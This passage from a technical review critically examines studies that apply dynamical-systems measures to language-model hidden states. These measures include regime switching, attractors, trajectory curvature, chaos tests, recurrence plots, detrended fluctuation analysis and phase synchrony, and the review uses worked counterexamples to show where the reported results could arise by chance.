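Persistence rose clearly in Llama-8B but, despite the paper's title, not in Qwen-14B. Transition structure sharpened in every pair, which Harrasse and colleagues call their most consistent evidence that reasoning training reorganises the dynamics.

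However, the transition measure adds almost nothing to the other two columns. If a regime stays the same with probability p, and no move to another regime is more likely than 1/K, its distance from uniform switching among K regimes is p − 1/K, wherever the other transitions lead. With the effective number of regimes as K, this formula gives 0.45 and 0.60 for Qwen-14B, and it matches all eight values in the table to within 0.02. The sharpening therefore comes from more regimes in Qwen-14B and from longer stays in each regime in Llama-8B. It does not show that the regimes follow one another in a more definite order.

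Persistence depends on the number of regimes. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a fit with too many regimes can have lower persistence and still describe the data equally well. Suppose a regime stays the same 90% of the time, and the fit splits it into two identical copies, choosing between them at random with equal probability. Each copy then persists only 45% of the time. When BIC was used to choose the number of regimes, the reasoning version of Qwen-14B had about twice as many effective regimes as the base version, which could hide a rise in persistence. When the researchers fixed the number at five and kept only the school mathematics problems that both versions solved, persistence rose from 0.71 to 0.90 in Qwen-14B and from 0.56 to 0.69 in Qwen-1.5B. But persistence fell in Llama-8B when the researchers fine-tuned it themselves on 100,000 reasoning texts.

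Longer solutions can also raise persistence. A solution with three stages has two switches, so the regime stays the same at 71% of the steps if the solution has 8 sentences and at 90% if it has 21. These match the two persistence values for Qwen-14B. Reasoning models usually write more, and none of the paper's controls equalised the number of sentences.

To find out what the regimes represent, Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence with a stage of reasoning. In Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Final answers had a separate regime in all three models examined. The regimes correspond to kinds of sentences, but these kinds also differ in wording and punctuation. A final answer often has a fixed format, and a sentence that expresses doubt may end in a question mark, which is the token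 at which the researchers recorded the state. Fitting the same switching model to each sentence's length, final token and share of digits would show how much of the regime sequence comes from format.

Harrasse and colleagues also argue that the regimes do not depend on the benchmark, because the transition tables from three of the four benchmarks had a similarity of at least 0.85. But systems that switch regimes in different ways can also score that high. Suppose one system cycles through four regimes in a fixed order and another chooses the next one at random. If both stay in their current regime 80% of the time, their tables have a similarity of 0.88.

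### Shuffling, swapping and transplanting

The sentence-shuffling control randomised the order of each solution's vectors before fitting the switching model. Shuffling cut the average stay in a regime on school mathematics from 6.1 sentences to 2.1 in the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B. It also turned the gain in R² over a single linear rule from positive to negative in every model. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences, but so would regimes fitted to any smooth series. A stricter test would fit the switching model to artificial series generated by the single linear rule.

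In the original order, switching added only 0.035 to 0.116 to R². On the two benchmarks for which the paper gives figures, it added more in the base model than in the reasoning model in all six pairs. If reasoning training created or strengthened distinct regimes, one would expect switching to add more in the reasoning model.

For the state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but swapped which regime each one applied to. R² fell substantially in all models, which they take as evidence that the regimes are genuinely distinct. But each rule is the best fit for its own regime's transitions, so it must do worse on another's. Swapping lowers R² even for noise, from 0.64 to −1.9 in the example with positive and negative values. The test also changes only the fitted model, not the language model.

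In the transplantation experiment, the researchers did intervene on language models. They selected problems that a base model had failed in all eight attempts. While the base model tried again, they compared its hidden state with the reasoning model's regimes every 20 tokens, looked up the most likely next regime, and pushed the state in the direction that regime's rule predicted. With eight new attempts per problem, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of the selected school mathematics problems and Llama-8B solved 46%. On the other benchmarks, they solved 22 to 33% of the selected problems.

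The baseline is zero because of how the problems were selected, so it does not show what the model would have done without the push. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails eight times in a row on 43% of problems, and at least one of eight new attempts would succeed on 57% of those. The experiment needs comparisons with new attempts without a push and with random pushes of the same size, but Harrasse and colleagues report neither.

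The intervention's design also makes it hard to call this a transplant of dynamics. The regimes persist about 80% of the time, so the most likely next regime is nearly always the current one, and the intervention mainly discourages switching. The researchers also applied it in the final layer, where it can affect later tokens only by changing which token is chosen next.

The pruning method, PrefixGuard, uses the regimes to choose among attempts at a solution. It starts four attempts, stops them at a quarter of the token budget and scores each one. The score combines the quality of the state vectors, the value and likelihood of the regime transitions, and a penalty for time spent in regimes that were more common in failed attempts. The method completes the highest-scoring attempt, adds some new ones and uses a similar score to choose the final answer. It was more accurate than a majority vote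 among attempts in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average.

This is the best evidence that the fitted models contain useful information about whether a solution will succeed. But the test sets had only 18 to 50 problems each, and the largest gain, 12.5 points, came in a setting where majority-vote accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. The score also combines several components, so some of the gain may come from components other than the regimes. Replacing the regime labels with random ones, or with labels based on wording, would isolate the regimes' contribution.

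### Models fitted to the output text

Some methods for detecting false statements apply the same mathematics to vectors from outside the language model under study. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, pass a finished response through a separate embedding model, which produces one vector per token. They reduce the vectors to 500 dimensions, add products of the leading dimensions, and fit one linear map to accurate responses and another to hallucinated ones. For a new response, they subtract the accurate-response map's total prediction error from the hallucinated-response map's. If the first error is 44 and the second is 41, the difference is −3. The method classifies a response as a hallucination when the difference is sufficiently negative.

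Wilson and Akrout report that their method matches or outperforms detectors that need several responses or outside sources. For some measures, they chose the threshold that gave the best result, which makes those figures optimistic.

They describe the vectors as observations of the language model's hidden dynamics, but the vectors depend only on the text and would be identical if a person had typed the same response. One of the embedding models, based on Llama-3, also processes text in both directions, so the vector at each token contains information about the next token. The two maps could differ because false responses tend to use vaguer wording or a different style. Testing pairs of responses that differ in a single name or date would show whether the method detects factual errors.

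## Attractors, chaos and the shape of trajectories

A recurrent network computes each state from the one before, so an analyst can take the update rule from the weights instead of fitting one to data, then find its fixed points and work out what happens near them. A transformer has no such rule within a layer, so terms like "attractor" and "chaos" need more care when the series comes from one.

### Fixed points in a recurrent network

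A recurrent network follows h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), where h is the state and x is the input. A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged while the input stays constant, usually at zero. If all nearby states move towards a fixed point, it is an attractor.

With zero input, a single unit with the rule h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)) has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. The slope of the rule is 2 at zero, so a small deviation from zero doubles at each step. At ±0.96 the slope is 0.17, so a small deviation shrinks by 83% per step. The unit can therefore store one bit. If it is at 0.96 and receives an input of −1.5 for one step, it drops to 0.39 and then returns to 0.96. An input of −2.5 takes it to −0.53, and it then moves to −0.96.

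In a network with many units, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces the slope. It lists how much a slight change in each unit's current value changes every unit's next value. Its eigenvalues have the same meaning as in DMD, but they come from the network's weights rather than from a fit to recordings.

Simulating the network finds only the stable fixed points, because the state runs away from the others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find both kinds by searching for states that minimise

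q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

For a network with discrete steps, q is half the squared distance the state moves in one step. At a fixed point, q is zero. Where q is small but not zero, the state moves so slowly that the same linear analysis still works. They repeat the search from many states the network visits while doing its task.

In one of their examples, a network of 1,000 units has to store the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs, which makes eight possible memories. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one per memory. Another 16 were saddles that attract the state along every direction except one, and the last two repelled it along four. Sussillo and Barak then varied the size of a pulse. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, and a strong enough pulse carried it past the saddle to the next memory. The saddles therefore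 help determine whether a pulse changes a memory, much as zero does in the one-unit example.

### A line attractor that adds up sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this procedure to text in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

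After its input was cut off, the LSTM's state nearly stopped moving within a few steps. A search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a single curve. Researchers call this curve a line attractor because the state can rest almost anywhere on it, and the state's position along the curve stores a number.

To see how long the network keeps that number, they linearised the rule around each fixed point:

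Δh(t) = J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t)

Here Δh is the state's deviation from the fixed point, and the two Jacobians give the effects of the previous state and the current word. An eigenvalue λ of J_rec corresponds to a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| tokens, after which a deviation has shrunk to 37% of its original size. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of the review the first word keeps 84% of its effect in the slowest mode and 17% in the next two.

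They then used J_inp to compute how individual words move the state. Positive words moved it one way along the curve, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The output weights lined up with the curve, so the network's answer depends on the final position. If "delicious" moves the state by 2, "friendly" by 1 and "slow" by −1, a review with one of each ends near 2, whatever their order.

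This account explains most of the network's accuracy. A classifier that only counts words reached 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and 88.5% on IMDB film reviews, against 86.9% for the LSTM. The LSTM's small advantage on Yelp may come from phrases such as "not bad", which counting gets wrong. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined such phrases with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with faster modes through which the effects of these two words faded.

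The linear approximation predicted each next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated over a review, and a fully linearised LSTM classified much less accurately than the original. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) instead fits nonlinear models on low-dimensional surfaces that pass through the fixed points. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors for N categories form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three.

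### What could settle along a transformer's token axis

None of this transfers directly to a transformer, which has no rule that turns one hidden state into the next. Its input also can't be cut off, because every position needs a token. The closest substitute is to repeat one token many times and check whether the hidden states settle.

They can do so without any attractor. In the toy model from earlier, each layer adds the average of the states below it. Suppose the embeddings 4, 0 and 5 precede a long run of 2s. The layer-1 state is then 2 plus the average of all embeddings so far, which gives 4.23 after ten repeats and 4.03 after a hundred. It approaches 4 because the repeated token gradually outnumbers the earlier ones. With a run of 3s, the state would approach 6 instead.

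A better sign of an attractor is that the network restores a state after a disturbance, but the obvious test, overwriting one hidden state, fails here too. The next token's state at the same layer doesn't change, which looks like perfect recovery but would also happen in an untrained model. In the toy model's higher layer, the effect on later positions is diluted as the number of tokens grows. A more informative test would alter the cached keys and values at many positions, then run the altered and unaltered versions on the same continuation. If the difference in their predictions shrank faster than dilution could explain, the network would be correcting the disturbance.

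Generated text differs because each token the model chooses becomes part of its input. At low temperatures, models can get stuck repeating a phrase, and similar hidden states then recur with each repetition. To test whether such a loop is an attractor, an analyst could insert an unrelated sentence and let the model continue. If the model returned to the phrase, the loop would be stable for the whole system of model, context and token choice. But the model might just be copying the earlier repetitions, which would still be in the context.

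*Chaos in reason* cites a cleaner case, in which a language model repeatedly paraphrases its own output and the text settles into a cycle. If each request contains only the latest version, that version determines what follows, so it is a state in the full sense. However, each time step is then a whole paraphrase rather than a token.

### How sharply the path turns

Even without a rule that links successive hidden states, an analyst can describe the path they trace. The most common measure is curvature, the angle between one step and the next:

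v(t) = h(t+1) − h(t)

c(t) = arccos[v(t) · v(t+1) / (‖v(t)‖ ‖v(t+1)‖)]

An angle of 0° means the path continues straight, and 180° means it turns back. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated states give an angle of about 120°, not 90°, because the middle state is the end of one step and the start of the next, so the two steps tend to point in partly opposite directions.

Curvature also depends on smoothness. For the first-order autoregressive series, the cosine of the angle between successive steps is −(1 − ρ)/2, so the angle is 120° for ρ = 0, 104° for ρ = 0.5 and 93° for ρ = 0.9. A slowly changing series has less curvature even though nothing makes it continue in the same direction. For a random walk the angle is 90°, so only angles below 90° indicate that each step tends to continue in the direction of the previous one.

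Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, proposed that models straighten their trajectories so that they can predict the next state by extrapolation. They measured curvature in GPT-2 XL for 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words. Curvature fell from the first layers to the middle ones and often rose again towards the last layers. An untrained copy showed no systematic change. The fall was larger in larger models of the same family and in models trained on more text, up to 100 million words.

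Two further results linked curvature to prediction. Sentences with more predictable words had lower curvature in the middle layers. Hosseini and Fedorenko also gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of a sentence and had it generate the next seven, choosing the most likely token each time. Its continuations had lower curvature than the human-written ones. We would expect this if the model extrapolates, but always choosing the most likely token also produces more common words and more repetition, which might lower curvature too.

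The plots for individual sentences in layers 1 and 20 have axes running from 100° to 130°, so these paths still turn sharply at nearly every token. In an autoregressive series, a fall from 120° to 110° requires only that ρ rise from 0 to 0.32. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge this kind of explanation, writing that prediction in language may benefit from slowly changing context, which would make trajectories straighter as a side effect. They suggest training models on artificial data with different context lengths to tell the two explanations apart. An easier first step would be to compare the measured angle with the angle implied by the autocorrelation.

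### Later tests of straightening

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Li and colleagues repeated the measurement in Gemma-2-27B, a 2024 Google model. Straightening, the drop in curvature relative to the first layer, was strongest in layers 15 to 25 and much weaker when they shuffled the words.

They also placed 36 words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model learned which words were neighbours, and the path through a new five-word walk became straighter. Across five context lengths, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words. Five averages that all rise with context length will usually correlate strongly, so the correlation adds little evidence beyond the shared trend.

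The grid result is hard to reconcile with extrapolation. In a random walk, the direction of the last move barely predicts the direction of the next, so continuing in a straight line would predict it poorly. A simpler explanation is that the model learns to give neighbouring words similar hidden states. This makes successive states more alike, which by itself lowers curvature.

In question-and-answer prompts, straightening depended on the part of the prompt. Given a list of countries with their capitals, the model's path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the straightness of its path through the answers did not change. With riddles, the path through the answers became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that paths straighten when a model continues a sequence, and that models use other mechanisms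 to map questions to answers.

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) tested whether curvature affects predictions in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. It compared the average curvature over the last few tokens with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. The correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, so curvature accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy.

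They then moved the hidden state at one token by a fifth of its distance to the next token's hidden state. They tried 300 moves per token for each of several kinds of direction. Moves in random directions, or along the main directions of variation across texts, changed curvature without a consistent effect on entropy. Moves that raised curvature within the plane of the two most recent steps also tended to raise entropy.

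This shows that directions along the path affect the model's predictions, but not necessarily that curvature does. Bending the path more sharply in this plane also moves the state back towards where it was two tokens earlier. The predictions might become less certain because the state now resembles an outdated one. The layers above receive the altered state, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its position from the effect of the path's angle.

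King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty or a reward for curvature. Among sentences where training had changed curvature as intended, the straighter models had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, and the more curved models had higher entropy on two. But prediction error on held-out text was similar in all the models, which suggests that straight trajectories are not important for predicting the next token.

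*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) also provides evidence against extrapolation. It found that the direction in which hidden states change hardly persists from one word to the next at the layer used for prediction, and it describes each word as effectively a fresh computation. Recent changes in the hidden states still help predict how much effort human readers need to process a word, which the study attributes to continuity in human writing.

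Curvature may be more useful as a marker of events in a text. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), trajectories straightened briefly at the last word of a sentence, and the largest step between tokens came right after. Averaging the same measures around commas and paragraph breaks would show how much of this pattern comes from punctuation.

### Latent reasoning steps as a dynamical system

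Latent-thought models are closer to the recurrent case, because each latent step starts from the vector that the previous step produced. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) studies two such methods, COCONUT and CODI, in versions of GPT-2 small trained on school mathematics. Each model takes six latent steps before it answers. Based on 8,792 problems, the paper concludes that CODI behaves like a stable attractor and COCONUT like an unstable, expanding system.

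Their main measure of stability compares the lengths of successive steps:

λ(t) = log(‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖ / ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖)

where z(t) is the latent vector at step t. They call this a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity. A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby trajectories separate, whereas this formula uses only one trajectory. When the values are added up, every step length except the first and last cancels. The long-run average is therefore close to zero for any trajectory that keeps moving within a bounded region. The rule x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)), a standard example of chaos, has a true exponent of ln 2, or 0.69, but an average of about zero on this measure.

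COCONUT's supposed instability was a single positive spike at the third step. It followed an unusually short step, and an ordinary step after a short one always gives a positive value. CODI's steps tended to point in opposing directions, but consecutive steps between unrelated vectors also have a cosine of about −0.5. The DMD plots add little, because six vectors of 768 coordinates allow the same meaningless perfect fit described in the previous section.

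They ran one direct test of sensitivity, in which they added noise to the input embeddings and compared the resulting latent steps with the originals. At the two lower noise levels, the steps diverged more on problems the model got wrong. Relative to vector size, COCONUT diverged more than CODI, but the researchers attribute this to COCONUT's smaller vectors. The test therefore gives little support to the two stability types. In their discussion, they link correct answers in CODI to shorter paths, but in their appendix they report slightly longer paths for correct answers with both methods.

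### Small disturbances in a reasoning model

*Chaos in reason* compares pairs of trajectories, as a test for chaos requires. In a chaotic system, a small initial distance d(0) grows on average as

d(t) ≈ d(0)e^(λt)

with a positive Lyapunov exponent λ, until it reaches the size of the region that the system occupies. With λ = 0.1, a distance of 0.0001 grows to 0.01 in 46 steps. On a logarithmic scale, this growth is a straight line.

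The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They added a random vector with a length of 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the embeddings of a prompt and generated text by always choosing the most likely token. They measured the cosine distance between the last-layer hidden states of two such runs over sliding windows of 16 tokens.

In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with the same tokens. While the tokens matched, the distance stayed small and sometimes shrank, giving a negative exponent. Once the tokens differed, the distance jumped. Exponential curves generally fitted poorly, and the researchers report no robust overall exponent. They instead use the number of tokens before the first difference.

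They nevertheless interpret the pattern as typical of chaos in systems with discrete states. On this view, trajectories stay close while they pass through regions that stretch the distance between them only weakly, and separate when they reach a region that stretches it strongly.

A threshold at the choice of token would produce the same pattern even if the disturbance did not grow gradually along the text. Suppose the two best candidates have scores of 5.000 and 4.998. A disturbance that lowers the first by 0.003 changes the choice, but at most other tokens the gap is too wide for it to matter. Once the choice changes, the runs continue from different texts, so their hidden states suddenly differ as they would for any two texts.

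The architecture also supports the threshold explanation. While both runs produce the same tokens, a disturbance in the prompt can reach a later hidden state only by passing up through the layers, so its growth can compound at most 28 times, however long the text. The study found that the greatest stretching by attention grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. If that holds, 28 layers can multiply a disturbance by at most some power of the text's length. This is slower than exponential growth, so a lasting positive exponent per token is impossible until the runs pick different tokens. Because tokens are discrete, the difference between the runs is then no longer small.

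The two explanations predict different effects of a smaller disturbance. For example, if a disturbance of constant size has a 1% chance of changing each token, the first difference appears after 100 tokens on average. Making the disturbance ten times smaller would lower the chance to about 0.1% and raise the average to about 1,000 tokens. If the disturbance instead grew by 10% per token, making it ten times smaller would delay the first difference by only about 24 tokens. Testing this would require more precise arithmetic, because the study's disturbances are no larger than the rounding noise it reports for activations, about 0.0005.

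A second test would give both runs the same fixed text and check whether the distance between them ever grows exponentially. The stretch before the two generated texts first differ is a short version of this test, and the distance did not grow exponentially there. The experiment does show that tiny changes to the input can lead to very different generated texts.

### Limiting how far attention can reach

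The researchers also restricted attention to the last w tokens. With w = 1, each token attended only to itself and the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they again stayed identical, because they produced enough identical tokens after the disturbed prompt to put it out of reach. With large windows, they diverged after a delay.

*Chaos in reason* concludes that attention carries the disturbance forward. Only attention could do this in a transformer while the tokens are the same, so the stability at intermediate windows is more informative. Stacked layers can relay a disturbance beyond the window, by up to 28 × (w − 1) tokens. If the program kept earlier hidden states, part of the disturbance could still have reached later tokens, but it was too weak to change any of them, whereas steady amplification along the text would have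 made it stronger.

The rapid divergence with very small windows may also have a simple cause. A model that sees only a few tokens predicts badly, so its top candidates may often be nearly tied. Recording the gap between the top two scores at each window size would show whether narrow gaps explain how soon the divergence occurs.

### Recurrence plots

A recurrence plot shows when a trajectory returns close to an earlier state. Both axes give token position, and the plot has a dot at (i, j) if the hidden states at tokens i and j are closer than a threshold. If a trajectory follows an earlier stretch of itself for six tokens, the dots form a diagonal line six tokens long. A regular cycle gives long, evenly spaced diagonals.

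*Chaos in reason* set the threshold so that 3% or 5% of pairs counted as close. Most dots were isolated in the first layer, while the last layer had many short diagonals of varying length. The researchers compare these to the diagonals of the Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos. Diagonals are short in a chaotic system because nearby stretches of the trajectory soon separate.

Repeated wording gives short diagonals as well. If a solution contains "so the total cost is" twice, the hidden states can be similar for those five tokens and then differ because the sentences continue differently. The researchers attribute grid-like patterns to lists and repeated templates, and blocks along the main diagonal to stretches on one subject. It would be useful to compare the same plot for human-written text that the model only reads. The model's choices cannot influence that text, so similar diagonals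 there would not be evidence of chaotic generation.

### Why dimension estimates must leave out neighbours

The last measure in *Chaos in reason* is the correlation dimension, which describes how trajectories fill space. Let C(ε) be the share of pairs of hidden states that are closer together than ε. Halving ε halves C(ε) for points spread along a line and divides it by four for points spread over a surface. In general, C(ε) grows as ε^D, and the analyst estimates the dimension D from the slope of log C(ε) against log ε. A fractional D can indicate the folded structure of a chaotic attractor.

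The pairs counted in C(ε) should come from a trajectory returning to the same region at different times, but hidden states at nearby tokens are often close simply because the series is smooth. With 1,000 tokens, 9,945 of the 499,500 pairs, or 2%, are at most ten tokens apart. The slope matters most at small ε, where C(ε) may be below 2%, so nearly all the pairs counted there could be from nearby tokens. In that case the estimate describes the smoothness of the path. A smooth curve gives a dimension near 1 and a random walk gives one near 2, even if neither ever returns to an earlier region.

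The standard remedy is to count only pairs that are more than a chosen number of tokens apart, such as the lag at which the autocorrelation has nearly vanished. The formula in *Chaos in reason* counts all pairs of different tokens, including neighbours. This matters most in the last layer, where the researchers found their evidence of low-dimensional chaos. It matters less in the first layer, where hidden states are still close to the token embeddings and neighbours have less in common.

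The length of the text also limits the dimension that can be measured. Observing C(ε) grow as ε^D over a tenfold increase in ε requires at least 10^D pairs. The measured D can therefore be at most 5.7 with 1,000 tokens, and at most 6.7 with 3,096 tokens, the context limit in this study. The researchers emphasise that the dimension is far below the model's 1,536 coordinates, but any estimate from so few tokens would be. They treat the estimate as a sign of structure, not a precise value, and their comparison with random vectors does show that the last-layer states are not independent points.

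When the model sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6, the pattern in the last layer broke down. The researchers infer that randomness suppresses chaos, but the hidden states depend only on the text, not on how each token was chosen, so the difference must lie in the texts. Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce more repetition, which adds close pairs. Comparing sampled and unsampled texts with equal repetition, and leaving out neighbouring tokens, would show whether any of the pattern remains.

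## Synchrony, long-range correlation and networks among units

Neuroscientists also measure how far correlations extend along a brain signal and how strongly different recording sites vary together. Researchers who applied these measures to language models have reported brain-like organisation. But most of the measures give a sizeable value even for unrelated or nearly memoryless series.

### Detrended fluctuation analysis

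A series' autocorrelation can fade exponentially, as in the first-order autoregressive model, or much more slowly, as a power of the lag. Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) uses one number to distinguish the two. *Detrended Fluctuation Analysis* (Hardstone, Poil and colleagues, 2012) describes its use on brain rhythms, whose strength often has correlations that fade in the slower way.

The analyst subtracts the mean m from the series x and computes the running total

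Y(k) = Σ (x(t) − m), summed over t = 1, …, k

The next step is to cut Y into windows of s tokens, fit a straight line in each window, and find the root-mean-square distance F(s) between Y and the lines. Suppose the running total in a four-token window is 1, 2, 1 and 0. The best line passes through 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which gives a distance of 0.55. After repeating this for several window lengths, the analyst fits

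F(s) ∝ s^H

The exponent H, often called the Hurst exponent, is the slope of log F(s) against log s. For independent values, F(s) doubles when the windows become four times as long, so H is 0.5. If the autocorrelation falls as the lag to the power −β, with β between 0 and 1, then H = 1 − β/2. When H is 0.7, for example, the autocorrelation at lag 1,000 is still a quarter of its value at lag 100.

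An autoregressive series has no such long memory, so its H should also be 0.5, but only in windows much longer than its timescale. Short windows give a higher value, and *Detecting Long-range Correlations with Detrended Fluctuation Analysis* shows that short windows inflate H even for independent values. Ugail and Howard used windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens for GPT-2-medium. The table gives the exponents calculated from the expected values of F(s) for series without long-range correlation.

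| Series | H from windows of 4–32 tokens | H from windows of 32–256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Autoregressive, ρ = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Autoregressive, ρ = 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Ugail and Howard report average exponents between 0.67 and 0.72 and interpret them as long-range correlation like that of a waking brain. A series with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between neighbouring tokens would produce the same exponents, even though its correlation falls below 0.01 within four tokens. *Detecting Long-range Correlations* suggests a correction that divides out the error found in uncorrelated data. This would return the exponent for independent noise to 0.50 but leave it at about 0.67 for a series with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring tokens.

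Longer windows solve the problem but need longer texts. *Markers of criticality in phase synchronisation* (2014) and *Effect of Trends on Detrended Fluctuation Analysis* both limit the largest window to a tenth of the series, so windows of up to 256 tokens need a text of about 2,560 tokens. EEG researchers have less trouble with this limit. For example, *Attenuation of temporal correlations of neuronal oscillations* applies DFA to the changing strength of a rhythm in windows of 1 to 15 seconds, which cover 10 to 150 cycles of a 10 hertz rhythm.

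An exponent above 0.5 can also come from the text. Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024), in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, measured how surprising each token was to Google's PaLM 2 in the first 2,048 tokens of long documents. Using an older method for estimating H, they found 0.70 ± 0.09 overall, 0.79 for computer code and 0.50 for lists of unrelated maths questions. A unit whose activation tracked only each token's surprise would have the same exponents.

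Sampling temperature also changes the text's exponent. In *A Tale of Two Structures*, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) found that instruction-tuned models wrote text with a higher H at low temperatures. They used only 400 tokens per document, which they warn makes their estimates less accurate. If activations at different temperatures differ in H, part of the difference may therefore come from the generated text.

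### Measuring long-range correlation directly

Plotting the autocorrelation itself avoids having to summarise it in one exponent. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, did this for whole hidden states. They subtracted the mean, scaled the states to an average squared length of one, and computed

c(τ) = average over texts of h(T − τ) · h(T)

where T is a fixed late position and τ is the lag. In Gemma 2 9B and other models, c(τ) fell more slowly in deeper layers.

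To find out why, they trained a small transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. A program generates each sentence from a single symbol by replacing every symbol with a pair of new ones, five times. A symbol one level above the tokens therefore determines two tokens, a symbol two levels up determines four, and so on. If the hidden states encode a symbol throughout the stretch of tokens it determines, the symbol should contribute to c(τ) only at lags within that stretch. In layer 4, the contributions of three such symbols ended at lags 2, 4 and 8, as predicted. These contributions and those of the other predicted codes together accounted for 55 to 95% of the measured autocorrelation. During training, each part of the autocorrelation curve appeared when the model learned the corresponding level.

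The evidence from natural text is weaker because no one knows the underlying symbols. Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoder features in their place and found that layers with more persistent features had more autocorrelation. Removing the persistent features reduced the autocorrelation, while removing a non-persistent one did not. But the features and the autocorrelation are both computed from the same hidden states, so the two measurements overlap heavily. Removing the slow parts of any series also makes it less persistent. The artificial sentences give a more independent test because the program that generates them fixes in advance how long each symbol should matter.

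### Phase and synchrony

Neuroscientists often measure whether units rise and fall together by comparing their phases. A signal's phase is its place in its cycle, from 0° at one peak to 360° at the next. A signal with many frequencies has no clear cycle, so the analyst first applies a band-pass filter. The Hilbert transform then shifts every frequency component of the filtered signal x(t) by a quarter of a cycle to give a second signal x̂(t). For example, it turns a cosine into a sine. The point (x(t), x̂(t)) circles the origin once per cycle, and its angle θ(t) is the phase.

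The usual measure of synchrony among N units treats each phase as an arrow of length one and averages the arrows:

R(t) = |exp(iθ₁(t)) + … + exp(iθ_N(t))| / N

R is 1 when all the phases are equal, 0.71 for two units a quarter of a cycle apart, and 0 for two units in opposite phases. Neuroscientists use the term metastability for the standard deviation of R(t) over time, and take a high value to mean that brain areas repeatedly fall in and out of synchrony.

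However, R also fluctuates when the units have nothing to do with one another, because random arrows never cancel exactly. For N independent random phases, with N large,

mean of R = √(π/4N), standard deviation of R = √((4 − π)/4N)

With 128 units, these are 0.078 and 0.041. A metastability of 0.041 is therefore the value expected by chance from 128 unrelated units. With 32 units, the chance value would be 0.082.

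### Five conditions in GPT-2

Ugail and Howard combined metastability with the DFA exponent and compared GPT-2-medium under five conditions, each with 15 runs of 256 generated tokens. In the first condition, prompts asked for explanations, proofs or plans. In the second, prompts told the model to repeat a word or phrase. The other three conditions reused the first set of prompts. One used a temperature of 2.5, which makes the text nearly random. In the other two, layers 20 to 23 were damaged, either by removing 12 of the 16 attention heads in each layer or by adding noise to the weights. GPT-2 is not trained to follow instructions, so it may not have reasoned in the first condition or repeated anything in the second.

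From each run, they took 128 coordinates from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 and computed the average H. They then converted it to a score that is highest at 0.7, a value they consider typical of waking brains:

H_eff = exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²))

To measure metastability (M), they filtered the series to 0.05–0.15 cycles per token (periods of about 7 to 20 tokens). They z-scored H_eff and M over all 75 runs and averaged the two to get the index Ψ′.

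| Condition | H | H_eff | M | Ψ′ (standard error) | Ψ′ from layers 1 and 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 (0.077) | 0.196 |
| Repetition prompts | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 (0.098) | −0.787 |
| High temperature | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 (0.063) | −0.048 |
| Heads removed | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 (0.088) | 0.444 |
| Noisy weights | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 (0.078) | 0.194 |

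All five values of M are at the chance level for 128 unrelated units. The filtered band is so narrow that 256 tokens contain only about 26 independent values of R, which lowers the expected M to about 0.040 and makes it vary by roughly 0.005 from run to run. The difference between two averages of 15 runs would then have a standard error of about 0.002, as large as the whole range of M in the table. The data therefore contain no evidence that the coordinates moved in and out of synchrony in any condition. Strong synchrony with small fluctuations could also give an M of 0.04. Reporting the average of R would distinguish this case from chance, because the average would be far above 0.078.

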